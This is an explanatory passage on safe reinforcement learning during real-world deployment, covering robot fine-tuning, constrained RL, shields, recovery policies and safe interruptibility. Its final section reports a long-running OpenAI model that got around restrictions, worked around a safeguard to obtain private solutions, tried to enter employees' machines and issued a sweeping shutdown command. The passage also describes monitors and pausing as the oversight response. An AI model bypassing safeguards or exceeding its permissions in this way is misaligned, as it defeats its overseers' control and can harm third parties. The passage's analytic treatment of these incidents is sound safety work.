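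If the slope of the error never exceeds some value *G*, one update can distort the weights by at most β · *G*. Suppose training makes *K* critic updates and changes the policy only once for every *M* of them. The total distortion is then at most

(*K* / *M*) · β · *G*

In simulated tests, As and colleagues compared updating the policy after every 1, 5, 10 or 20 critic updates, and reduced the step size from 0.0003 to 0.00001. Together, the largest changes divide the limit on distortion by 20 × 30 = 600. Learning became much more stable on all the robots, including two with legs, which had moved to a more slippery floor.

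The same change also makes the useful part of each update smaller, so by itself it would only slow training down. It helps because the critic is updated 20 times between policy updates, which lets it correct some of its errors against real outcomes before the next policy update.

### The recipe on three real robots

As and colleagues then did more than 100 training runs on real hardware, with three random seeds for each configuration. A robot arm had to use a camera to find a cube, then grasp it and lift it to a target. A four-legged robot had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot as fast as possible. All three started with policies trained in simulation. On the real hardware, the arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car often overshot.

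The four-legged robot struggled partly because the researchers had deliberately trained it on a narrow range of speeds. When they used the full range, the policy worked well on the real robot without further training, so in this case a wider simulation would have been an easier remedy than more training in the real world.

All three robots improved when the policy changed once per 20 critic updates with a smaller step size, but none did when it changed after every critic update with the same step size as the critic. The comparison on real robots changed both the update frequency and the step size at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

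A warm start, in which the simulator-trained policy runs unchanged to collect real experience before training begins, was less consistently important. It lasted 20 episodes for the arm and five for the other robots. Without it, the car and the four-legged robot did significantly worse, but the arm learned just as successfully.

Developers can also keep using the data from simulation, on which the critic is already fairly accurate. In one set of tests, half of the training data came from the simulator at first, and this share fell to zero over five episodes. Training became faster and more stable, even without a warm start. Developers have to phase out the simulated data because it reflects the wrong physics. Performance on all three robots also rose as the researchers added more data from earlier real runs.

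Finally, developers have to restore the whole state of the training program when they move from simulation to reality. This includes the slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the targets, the setting that controls how randomly the policy acts, and the optimiser's record of recent updates, which affects the size of the next ones. As and colleagues warn that leaving out such details can cause instability, but they did not separately test the effect of restoring the optimiser's record.

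With the full recipe, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including time for resets and data transfer. After 20 attempts, the car parked faster and more accurately. The number of runs makes these results more convincing than a single demonstration. But each score covers only the task the robot was practising, so developers would still need to check whether it had forgotten anything else.

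### Robots that learned from their own work

Earlier experiments had shown that practice on an unfamiliar surface could fix a failing policy. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, trained a four-legged robot on flat ground in simulation and then put it on a lawn. It hardly moved when it tried to walk forwards and tended to trip when walking backwards. After less than two hours of operation, it walked steadily in both directions. The robot also had to side-step on carpet, a doormat and a foam mattress, where it at first twitched violently and fell. It learned to do so on each surface with less than 2.5 hours of practice.

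Smith and colleagues also compared this approach with policies that adapt without changing their weights, like the one that solved the Rubik's cube. In simulation, these policies did well on ground similar to what they had trained on, but much worse on rugged or very slippery ground. The policy that kept training also failed there at first, then improved. The researchers fine-tuned the policy separately for each surface, so this is not evidence that one policy can learn them all in turn.

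Google tried real-world training on a much larger scale, with 23 robots that sorted waste in three office buildings. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning that controlled each robot's arm and base, helped by a separate vision network that marked misplaced objects. The researchers retrained the policy in batches on 9,527 hours of robot experience and on simulated data. The final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects in test scenes, compared with 67% for a policy trained only in simulation.

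Most of the real experience came from practice rooms, where 20 robots completed 540,000 attempts in four months. Work in the offices added only 32,500, because people threw away a limited amount of rubbish and many situations occurred only once. The researchers therefore copied the most common office scenes into the practice rooms. The warehouse robot would have the same problem. Only 0.5% of its trips cross wet floors, so a developer who relied on its ordinary work would wait a long time for useful practice.

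In the offices, the robots cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two quiet periods with 15 and 51 visits to waste stations, but by only 39% in a busier period with 277 visits. The waste had become more varied, with overflowing bins and densely packed objects. Some items were too large for the gripper, which more training could not have fixed. The buildings were probably not the problem, because the robots succeeded 93% of the time in both the offices and the practice rooms when the researchers set up similar scenes.

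Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a similar approach to a much larger model, a successor to the π0.5 model that F4R retrained. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained it first on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations instead of simulation. Its results are therefore evidence about learning from deployment, but not about closing a sim-to-real gap. Each round of improvement has four steps:

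1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether it succeeded. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many time steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The training program uses these predictions to label each action. If 100 steps remained and the network predicts 40 after another 50 steps, the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If the gain exceeds a threshold, the label is positive.
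4. The policy learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the developers always set the label to positive.

In every round, both networks restart from their original pretrained versions but train on all the data collected so far for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. It offers some protection against the kind of gradual loss that As and colleagues describe, though developers have to repeat the fine-tuning each round.

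On some of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The failure rate matters more to a developer worried about reliability. If failures fell from 20% to 10% of attempts, the success rate would rise only from 80% to 90%, so most of a doubling in successes per hour would come from greater speed. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

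More recent projects pool the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared a policy that improved through reinforcement learning on their attempts and human corrections. The policy averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and improved most on long tasks.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports results from 96 robots. Success on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement did not come only from adapting to the quirks of individual robots. The method fine-tunes a shared policy on useful experience that it retrieves in response to failures, so the results are good evidence for learning from deployment, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning. In both projects,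 the robots improved at tasks they were practising, which doesn't establish how they would handle a new kind of failure.

### What real practice costs

Someone or something has to put the robot back after each attempt. In the experiments by As and colleagues, people did this by hand. Smith and colleagues trained a separate recovery policy to get the robot back on its feet. They trained it in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre in random orientations and rewarding it for rolling upright and standing. On the real surfaces, the robot recovered from every fall. It also alternated between walking forwards and backwards to stay near its starting point, though a person still had to move it occasionally. This kind of recovery policy can't undo damage to the robot's surroundings, such as a broken parcel or a fallen shelf.

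Rewards are also harder to measure outside a simulator, because the exact position of every object is no longer available. Google had people label the practice attempts. At five seconds per label, 540,000 attempts would take 750 hours. Smith and colleagues avoided labeling by calculating the reward from the robot's own sensors. They estimated its speed partly by assuming that a foot touching the ground is not moving. A slipping foot breaks this assumption, so the reward may be least accurate on slippery ground, where the robot most needs to learn.

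Human corrections have limits too. Amin and colleagues note that a person taking over from the robot disrupts the task, and that even experts don't correct the robot consistently or teach it subtle improvements such as working faster. Their method labels every correction as positive, so the policy also learns to copy the bad ones.

Retesting a policy after it changes also takes time. The warehouse robot's test of 300 wet-floor trips, described earlier, takes six days. Developers who release a new version every week have just enough time to test each one, if they use nearly every wet trip for testing. If the policy changes every day, it will have changed several times before the first test ends, and the result will apply to an outdated version.

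The problem is worse if each robot learns separately. A fleet of 100 robots would soon have 100 different policies, each needing its own 300-trip test. If developers instead pool the robots' experience and send one frozen policy back to the fleet, they need only one test, but every robot will share any fault that the test missed.

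## Safety constraints during real-world training

Testing a frozen policy before release protects the people who meet the robot afterwards, but not those around it during training. While a real robot learns by trial and error, any mistake might break a motor or injure someone. Developers can include a limit on accidents in the training objective, so that the agent learns to have fewer of them. They can also add a second system that overrides dangerous actions while the agent learns.

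### A limit on expected accidents

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward after each action, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 for anything else. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here *J*(π) is the expected reward over an episode, *C*(π) is the expected cost, and *d* is a limit that the developers choose.

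Developers could simply subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall, but they would have to guess which penalty leads to an acceptable number of falls. The Lagrangian method finds the penalty during training. It combines reward and cost into one quantity:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ · (*C*(π) − *d*)

The number λ acts as the price of a fall. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy to raise *L* at the current price.
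2. Run the policy for a while and measure its average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above *d* and lower it if the cost was below *d*, but never let λ fall below zero.

In the third step, λ changes by η · (*C* − *d*), where η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose a walking robot has a slow gait, which earns 6 points per episode with 0.05 falls, and a fast gait, which earns 10 points with 0.3 falls. The limit is 0.1 falls per episode. The penalty per fall starts at zero, so the robot uses the fast gait and exceeds the limit by 0.2. With a step size of η = 9, the penalty rises by 1.8 points each round. After nine rounds it passes 16 points, and the slow gait becomes the better choice. The penalty then hovers around 16, and the robot settles into four slow rounds for every fast one, which averages exactly 0.1 falls per episode.

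If each round lasts 10 episodes, however, the robot will have fallen about 27 times in the first nine rounds, three times as often as the limit allows. The method pushes the policy towards the limit but doesn't prevent violations before the policy reaches it.

Some training runs never meet their safety limit. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested two constrained methods on three simulated robots, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The methods were a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps each policy update small and is designed to stay within the limit at every update. Both met the limit on the easiest robot. On a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times the limit. Over all of training, the robot fell about twice as often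 with CPO as with ordinary, unconstrained PPO.

Constrained methods can also damage a policy that already works, which is a risk when developers retrain a deployed agent. Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) used three of these methods to fine-tune policies that had already learned to push or kick objects in simulation. In one pushing task, the best of the three had an average return of 421 after fine-tuning, compared with 4,594 for the researchers' own method, which uses a recovery policy. The researchers suspect that the constrained objectives moved the policy too far from what it had learned.

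### What the limit permits

A robot may fall often even if its policy meets the limit exactly. A limit of 0.1 falls per episode allows 50 expected falls over 500 episodes. If the episodes are independent and each ends at the first fall, the total will be between about 37 and 63 in 95% of 500-episode runs. Fifty falls may be acceptable for a small robot on a padded floor, but 50 collisions between a driverless car and pedestrians would not be.

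The limit also doesn't restrict when or where the falls happen. A robot could fall in each of its first 50 episodes and never again, or fall only on stairs. A fall counts as 1 whether the robot lands on grass or on a child, unless the developers weight the two differently.

Many formulations discount later costs as well as later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a fall at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a fall. Developers who want to limit the actual number of falls have to allow for this when they choose *d*.

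### Protection at every step

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that breaks a rule. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives such a rule from a budget for the whole episode:

limit for the next action = remaining budget / remaining steps

If a car is allowed 10 units of risk over 100 steps, its limit starts at 0.1 per step. If it has used 8 units after 50 steps, the limit drops to 2/50 = 0.04. As long as every action stays within its limit, the total can't exceed 10 units. The shield lowers the limit further when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

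Tomashevskiy added this shield to a policy that had already finished training, and it cut the average collision rate across four simulated driving tasks from 0.082 to 0.007. The result doesn't show how well an agent learns while a shield filters its actions. The guarantee assumes that the shield estimates risk accurately and that some permitted action always exists, but a car that is already skidding may not have one.

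When developers can't write a rule for danger, they can train a safety critic to estimate it. Unlike an ordinary critic, it predicts how likely an action is to lead to a violation:

*Q*_risk = *c* + (1 − *c*) · γ · (average *Q*_risk at the next step)

The cost *c* is 1 if the action causes a violation and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, an action that causes a fall immediately scores 1. An action that makes a fall certain one step later scores 0.9, and two steps later 0.81. Earlier actions that lead to a fall therefore also get high scores, so the system can step in early.

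When a rule or a safety critic signals danger, a recovery policy takes control, steers the robot back to a safe state and returns control to the agent. Smith and colleagues' recovery policy stood their robot up after it had fallen, whereas the policies described here are meant to prevent the fall. These policies resemble the fallbacks that protect deployed agents, except that the agent is still learning, so every intervention also changes its training data.

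Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied this arrangement to walking robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022). Adapting the robot took about 115 minutes per task, according to *SLowRL* (2026), in which Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues set out to shorten that time.

### Safety from the first real trial

A recovery policy that learns from its own mistakes on the real robot is little use for the first trials. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a stage between the simulator and the real world:

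1. In simulation, one policy learns the task and a backup policy learns to avoid collisions. A safety critic learns how close the robot would come to a collision, at worst, if the backup policy took over.
2. In the "lab", a more realistic environment, the agent continues training. Whenever the critic predicts danger, the backup policy replaces the agent's action.
3. Before deployment, the developers calculate a lower bound on how safely and how well the policies will perform in new real environments.

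The researchers tested the scheme on robots that navigate indoors by camera, including a real four-legged robot. They calculated its bound using PAC-Bayes, a form of statistical learning theory. If the lab environments are independent samples from the same distribution as the real ones, the bound holds with high probability for the average over new environments.

A bound of 90% doesn't guarantee that any particular building is safe, because a robot that always crashes in one building out of ten could still satisfy it. The bound also no longer applies if the real environments differ systematically from the lab.

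*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the lab and aims to meet the cost limit on first contact with the real world. It addresses a weakness of domain randomisation, which averages the cost over many simulators. If a policy causes 0.02 falls per episode in nine simulators and 0.6 in the tenth, the average is 0.078. That is within a limit of 0.1, but the real robot may behave like the tenth simulator.

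SPiDR therefore makes uncertain actions more expensive during training:

new cost = *c* + λ · *v*

Here λ is a fixed weight, whereas in the Lagrangian method it changes. The program calculates *v* by simulating the same action in several simulators with different settings and adding up the variances of their predictions. On a straight, dry aisle, the simulators would predict similar positions for the warehouse robot. If the robot took a corner fast, small differences in friction would make the predicted positions vary widely, so *v* would be large and the robot would learn to slow down.

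According to the method's safety theorem, the real-world cost is at most the average cost in simulation plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the simulators and reality. If λ · *v* is always at least as large as this term, a policy that keeps the new cost within the limit also keeps the real-world cost within it. Developers can't check that condition before deployment, because measuring the mismatch requires real data.

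SPiDR was tested by As, Qu and colleagues on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a physical Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. SPiDR's policies also performed the race car's task better, because the others drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while a competing method with its default settings followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

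By the earlier test for clean runs, ten trials without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of up to about 26%.

The simulators' predictions may also agree and all be wrong. If none of the simulators includes the film of water that lifts a wheel, *v* will be small where the robot is about to slide. In a simulated racing test where the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, SPiDR was the only method tested that met the limit. A margin based on disagreement about known effects can therefore sometimes be large enough to cover unknown ones, but this is not guaranteed.

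### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for evaluating a new policy before its first real-world trial. It requires an existing policy that works safely in the real world. Developers train a replacement in simulation, then use records from the old policy's real-world use to estimate how the replacement would perform. They give the replacement control only after it passes this evaluation.

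The estimate relies on importance weighting. Suppose that at a certain corner the old policy brakes late on 10% of trips and early on the other 90%. Collisions occurred on 2% of the late-braking trips and 0.1% of the others. The replacement would brake late on 50% of trips, five times as often, so each recorded late-braking trip gets a weight of 5. Each early-braking trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average gives an expected collision rate of 1.05% for the replacement, compared with 0.29% for the old policy.

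An episode's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. Ten late-braking decisions in a row, each with a weight of 5, would have a combined weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, and a single such trip could outweigh the rest of the data. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep the replacement policy close to the old one and cap the weights.

Dejavu then calculates an upper confidence bound on the replacement's cost and releases it only if this bound is below the limit. This suits an agent that keeps improving, because developers can check the bound as often as they like while records come in without weakening the guarantee, and the total risk of ever releasing an unsafe policy stays fixed however many policies they test. The simplest way to keep the total risk fixed is to allot half of the permitted risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on, since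 these fractions add up to 1. Dejavu improves on this by reassigning a successful test's share of the risk to later tests.

In the experiments, the researchers allowed a 7.5% chance that any test would pass an unsafe policy and a 2.5% chance that the original policy was unsafe. Together, these limits guarantee with at least 90% probability that no policy ever in use exceeds the limit on unsafe behavior. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator. A bad simulator produces bad candidates, which fail the test or take longer to pass.

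All the evidence comes from three simulated benchmarks, with a deliberately inaccurate simulator as the training environment. Across 20 runs of each, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. CPO earned the most reward by training directly in the target environment, but it often released policies that broke the limit.

The method needs a lot of data. The experiments allowed up to 10 million steps of real operation in two of the benchmarks, which would take a single robot more than 11 days of non-stop work at 10 steps per second. The guarantee also assumes that the environment doesn't change and that each recorded episode is independent. Records of the old policy on dry floors can't be used to certify its replacement for wet ones. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit, so a certified policy may still have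 50 falls in 500 episodes.

### Results from real robots

SLowRL combines a recovery policy with a restriction on how far retraining can change the agent. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues freeze the weights of a policy trained in simulation and add a small correction to each layer:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*W*₀ is the grid of frozen weights, and *B* and *A* are much thinner grids that training can change. In the most restricted version, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so the correction to a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 512 adjustable numbers, compared with the layer's 65,536 weights. This method is called low-rank adaptation, and developers of language models use it widely. Control switches to the recovery policy when the robot leans too far.

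The paper's headline result is a 46.5% reduction in training time compared with adjusting all the weights, averaged from 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping. Both figures come from moving a policy between two simulators. On a real Unitree Go2, the researchers report results only for the jump. After 60 minutes of training, SLowRL had raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full retraining with the same recovery policy levelled off near −15.

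The restriction also seems to have prevented falls. Over four training runs per task, full retraining without protection averaged 14.25 failures for trotting and 69 for jumping. Adding the recovery policy reduced these averages to 7.5 and 17.5 (the paper's text gives 27 instead of 17.5), and SLowRL averaged 0 and 2. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues do not specify whether these failures happened in simulation or on the real robot, so "near-zero violations" has not yet been established on hardware.

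Li and colleagues trained a Franka robot arm on three real-world tasks: pushing an object past a wall, pushing it around a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds. A learned model of the environment predicted a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy took over if the model predicted a failure. Both had learned from 30 to 60 minutes of human remote-controlled demonstrations per task, including deliberate failures, and they stayed fixed while the arm practised.

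Across 50 real-world training episodes per task, this reduced failures by an average of 73.1% compared with the same training without protection. In simulation, the reduction was 43.6%. The real-world failure count is the number of moments in a failed state, so one long accident may count several times.

Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% gain in performance, which, according to their published returns, is the protected arm's improvement over its starting point. The unprotected arm improved by about 15% by the same measure, although it started lower and finished behind on two of the three tasks. The protection prevented many failures without stopping the arm from learning, but there is little evidence that it made learning faster.

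In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a Franka arm to plug in a USB connector without hitting the circuit board or pressing too hard. Their safety critic estimates the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence. The table shows averages from three training sessions of three hours each.

| Protection during training | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
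|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI's critic, using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI's critic, using risk and lack of evidence | 15 | 83% |

All the protected versions used the same recovery policy, so the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of intervening when there is little evidence. The improvement was smaller in two simulated tasks, where SEVI cut unsafe events compared with the ordinary safety critic by 30% when the arm pulled a block from a stack and by 13% when it carried a nut to a peg. Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still an average of one every 12 minutes.

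### When the recovery policy is weak

A recovery policy usually takes over well before a fall is certain, so it takes over often. Suppose an unprotected robot would fall in 40% of its episodes. With a cautious trigger, the recovery policy takes control 20 times per episode, mostly when the robot would not have fallen. If it succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of at least one fall per episode is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. It has to succeed about 97.5% of the time to match the unprotected robot.

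Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues found this effect in simulation. A two-legged walker had about three times as many falls with recovery policies below their quality threshold as with unprotected PPO, and it failed to learn its task. The table shows total falls during training for their three main robots, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | HalfCheetah (runs in a flat plane) | Ant (four legs) | Go1 (four legs) |
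|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with Lagrangian method | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Recovery policy, uncorrected learning | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Recovery policy, uncorrected learning and a penalty for interventions | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The recovery policy succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on HalfCheetah and Go1, but in only 70% to 91% on Ant. On Ant, the two uncorrected methods fell more often than unprotected PPO. The agent never learned to avoid dangerous states, and the recovery policy kept failing to rescue it. SafeExplorer fell far less often with the same recovery policy, so how the agent learns from interventions matters as well as their quality. CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on Ant but earned less than half as much reward.

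The table leaves out falls that happened while the recovery policies were learning. When those are counted in full, PPO has 21 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah instead of 255 times, 2 times as many on Ant instead of 43, and 2.8 times as many on Go1 instead of 21. Developers can avoid these real-world falls by training the recovery policy in a simulator, and can reuse the policy for several tasks. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues recommend measuring how often it succeeds before relying on it.

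### How interventions change what the agent learns

An agent that learns from experience also learns from being interrupted. In an example adapted from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), a warehouse robot earns 1 point for fetching a parcel from the yard and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. When it rains, staff stop the robot in the yard and carry it inside, and it earns nothing. If it rains half the time, a trip to the yard earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. By trying to keep it dry, the staff have accidentally taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

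Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property as long as the interruptions leave it enough opportunity to explore. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available action next, regardless of what it actually does. The robot would therefore still learn that continuing the yard trip is worth 1 point. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent took next, so forced actions distort its estimates unless its update rule is changed slightly. The proofs apply to learners that can keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which a robot with a camera can't do.

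PPO has a similar weakness to Sarsa's. It raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns, so if the training program treats the recovery policy's actions as the agent's own, PPO updates the agent based on choices the agent didn't make. The usual correction, importance weighting, divides by the probability that the recovery policy would choose an action. But many recovery policies always choose the same action in a given state. When actions are continuous, such a policy has no probability density to divide by, so the weight can't be computed.

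SafeExplorer's solution is to leave those steps out of the update:

change in weights ∝ E[ *R* · Σ *m*_t · ∇log π(*a*_t | *s*_t) ], summed over all time steps *t*

Here *R* is the return for the whole episode, and the slope ∇log π points towards weights that make action *a*_t more likely in state *s*_t. The mask *m*_t is 1 when the agent was in control and 0 when the recovery policy was. The update therefore doesn't treat the recovery policy's actions as the agent's choices, but *R* still includes their consequences. If the agent leans too far and the recovery policy fails to save it, the failure lowers *R*, which counts against the agent's earlier actions. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues prove that this gives the correct direction, on average, for improving the agent and recovery policy as a pair. The full algorithm makes further approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

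Besides the mask, SafeExplorer uses a more accurate estimate of what follows a recovery and trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded. On HalfCheetah, a version with only the mask earned the lowest reward of all the variants tested. On Ant, the selective imitation made the biggest difference. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the agent averaged 3,124 points, compared with 299 for unprotected PPO, so it had learned to stay upright without help.

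SafeExplorer's agent receives no reward during recovery, which encourages it to stay where it doesn't need help. That is useful if every intervention signals real danger, but a robot that learned to avoid a human's stop button might also learn to avoid the human. Safe interruptibility instead aims to keep interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. But if someone stops the robot each time it approaches a wet corner too fast, it never experiences the crash and may go on treating that speed as safe. Its developers then have to keep the protection in place after training or teach it about the danger in some other way.

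### Whether the safety model can recognise the danger

A more basic objection to learned protection is that it may be circular. The agent needs help because it has met a situation that its training didn't cover. If the safety critic was trained in the same simulator, on the same dry floors, a wet floor is as unfamiliar to the critic as it is to the agent. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues make this point about safety critics trained in simulation. A safety critic can mistakenly approve the action that causes the crash, just as errors in an ordinary critic can set off the downward spiral described earlier.

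One response is to base the alarm on a measurement that indicates danger in any environment. SLowRL's trigger uses the robot's tilt, and a robot leaning at 40 degrees is in danger on any floor. But people have to choose the threshold, and Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues found that learning it in simulation often didn't work. A correct alarm also doesn't help if the recovery policy has never encountered a floor this slippery. Tilt also doesn't reveal many other dangers, such as a robot driving towards a person.

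SEVI treats ignorance as a reason to intervene, which only partly solves the problem. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cables in the USB task, SEVI's critic caught 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82% in familiar conditions. An ordinary safety critic caught 51% and an ensemble caught 43%. SEVI's critic let 91% of safe attempts proceed, so a lower threshold for intervening might have caught more unsafe attempts, but with more interruptions.

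Developers can also give the safety model real data. Li and colleagues did so by deliberately steering their robot arm into failures, which works for failures that people can foresee and stage easily. Dejavu uses the old policy's real records, which avoids the simulator's errors. But it needs a policy that is already safe in the new conditions, and a developer whose robot has just started skidding may not have one.

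Of the safety constraints used in training, physical limits such as speed caps depend least on recognising danger. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whether or not any network has detected that the floor is wet. But a robot that practises at half speed learns little about stopping from full speed. Its developers have to raise the limit in steps, and at each step the robot moves at a speed it has not tried on that floor.

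## Pausing and retraining language-model agents

A speed cap protects people from a robot that doesn't recognise danger. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent, which acts by writing text and running commands on a computer, is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what the agent can read, change or contact. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got past such limits, or reached real systems because someone had set the limits up wrongly. Both companies paused part of their work, and OpenAI described how it retrained one agent and returned it to use.

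### What takes the place of the simulator

After learning to predict text, a language model can learn by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a search engine. The model is the policy. It observes the task, its own earlier steps and the tools' output, and its action is the next piece of text, which may be a command. To train it to fix software bugs, for example, developers repeat these steps:

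1. Put a copy of a faulty program in a fresh sandbox and describe the bug.
2. Let the model read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes or runs out of time.
3. Test the repaired program and give a reward if it passes.
4. After many attempts at many tasks, adjust the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

Developers call each combination of task, sandbox and scoring program an environment. A large collection of these environments serves the same purpose as a robot's simulator. In the University of Washington's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning*, researchers used existing tool simulators and chose tasks whose results they could check against known answers, which reduced the need to simulate users.

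The user is the hardest part of a coding agent's environment to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues train Composer, the agent in the programming tool Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they point out that a sandbox can copy a programmer's computer much more faithfully than a simulator can copy a robot's surroundings. But the environment also includes the person directing the agent, and a model of that person will have errors.

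Long real-world tasks add further differences. The work may last for days, so an instruction given at the start can be thousands of steps back. The agent may share machines with other people, or have no permitted way to finish the task.

An agent is more likely to take an unwanted action during a longer task, even if the risk at each step stays the same. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independently of the other steps, it will take at least one in about 2% of 20-step tasks and 86% of 2,000-step tasks. Developers who test it only on short tasks could easily conclude that it behaves well.

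### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had recently announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave the model to a limited number of employees and monitored what it did. OpenAI does not say how much of the model's behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

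The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In an internal evaluation, it had instructions to post results only on an internal channel, but it was working on a public benchmark whose rules called for public submissions. It followed the benchmark's rules and got around a restriction to publish. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

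In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around a safeguard that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

The company paused internal access and turned the incidents into new evaluations to make its tests better reflect the length and content of real work. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long tasks. When it trained the model to retain them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer.

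OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole history of a task instead of one action at a time. If the monitor detects that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards.

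### How much the replay can show

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in a successful repair. Its admission that its tests missed serious misbehaviour is more credible than its claim to have dealt with the misbehaviour, because the admission is embarrassing.

OpenAI did not publish the number of replayed situations or the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught. Even if they caught every serious action in 20 situations, they could still miss a serious action in up to 14% of similar situations, according to the earlier rule for clean runs. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay was no more independent a test than re-creating a fall that Spot has already practised.

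When OpenAI replayed a task, the language model didn't necessarily misbehave again, because it chooses its words partly at random and OpenAI could not rebuild every situation exactly. A replay without misbehavior therefore doesn't show that the safeguards would have worked.

The severity ratings also need care, because behaviour that caused little harm in these cases could cause more next time. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to get into other employees' machines and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

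The weeks without a serious incident are encouraging, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks the model completed in that time, and the monitor may have missed incidents. Because OpenAI introduced the training, monitoring and user controls together, outsiders can't tell whether the model tried to break rules less often or the monitor became better at stopping it.

### Unfamiliar, untested or rewarded

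A gap in testing explains why the failures surprised OpenAI, but not what caused them. Long tasks may have been outside the model's training distribution, or training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks regardless of restrictions.

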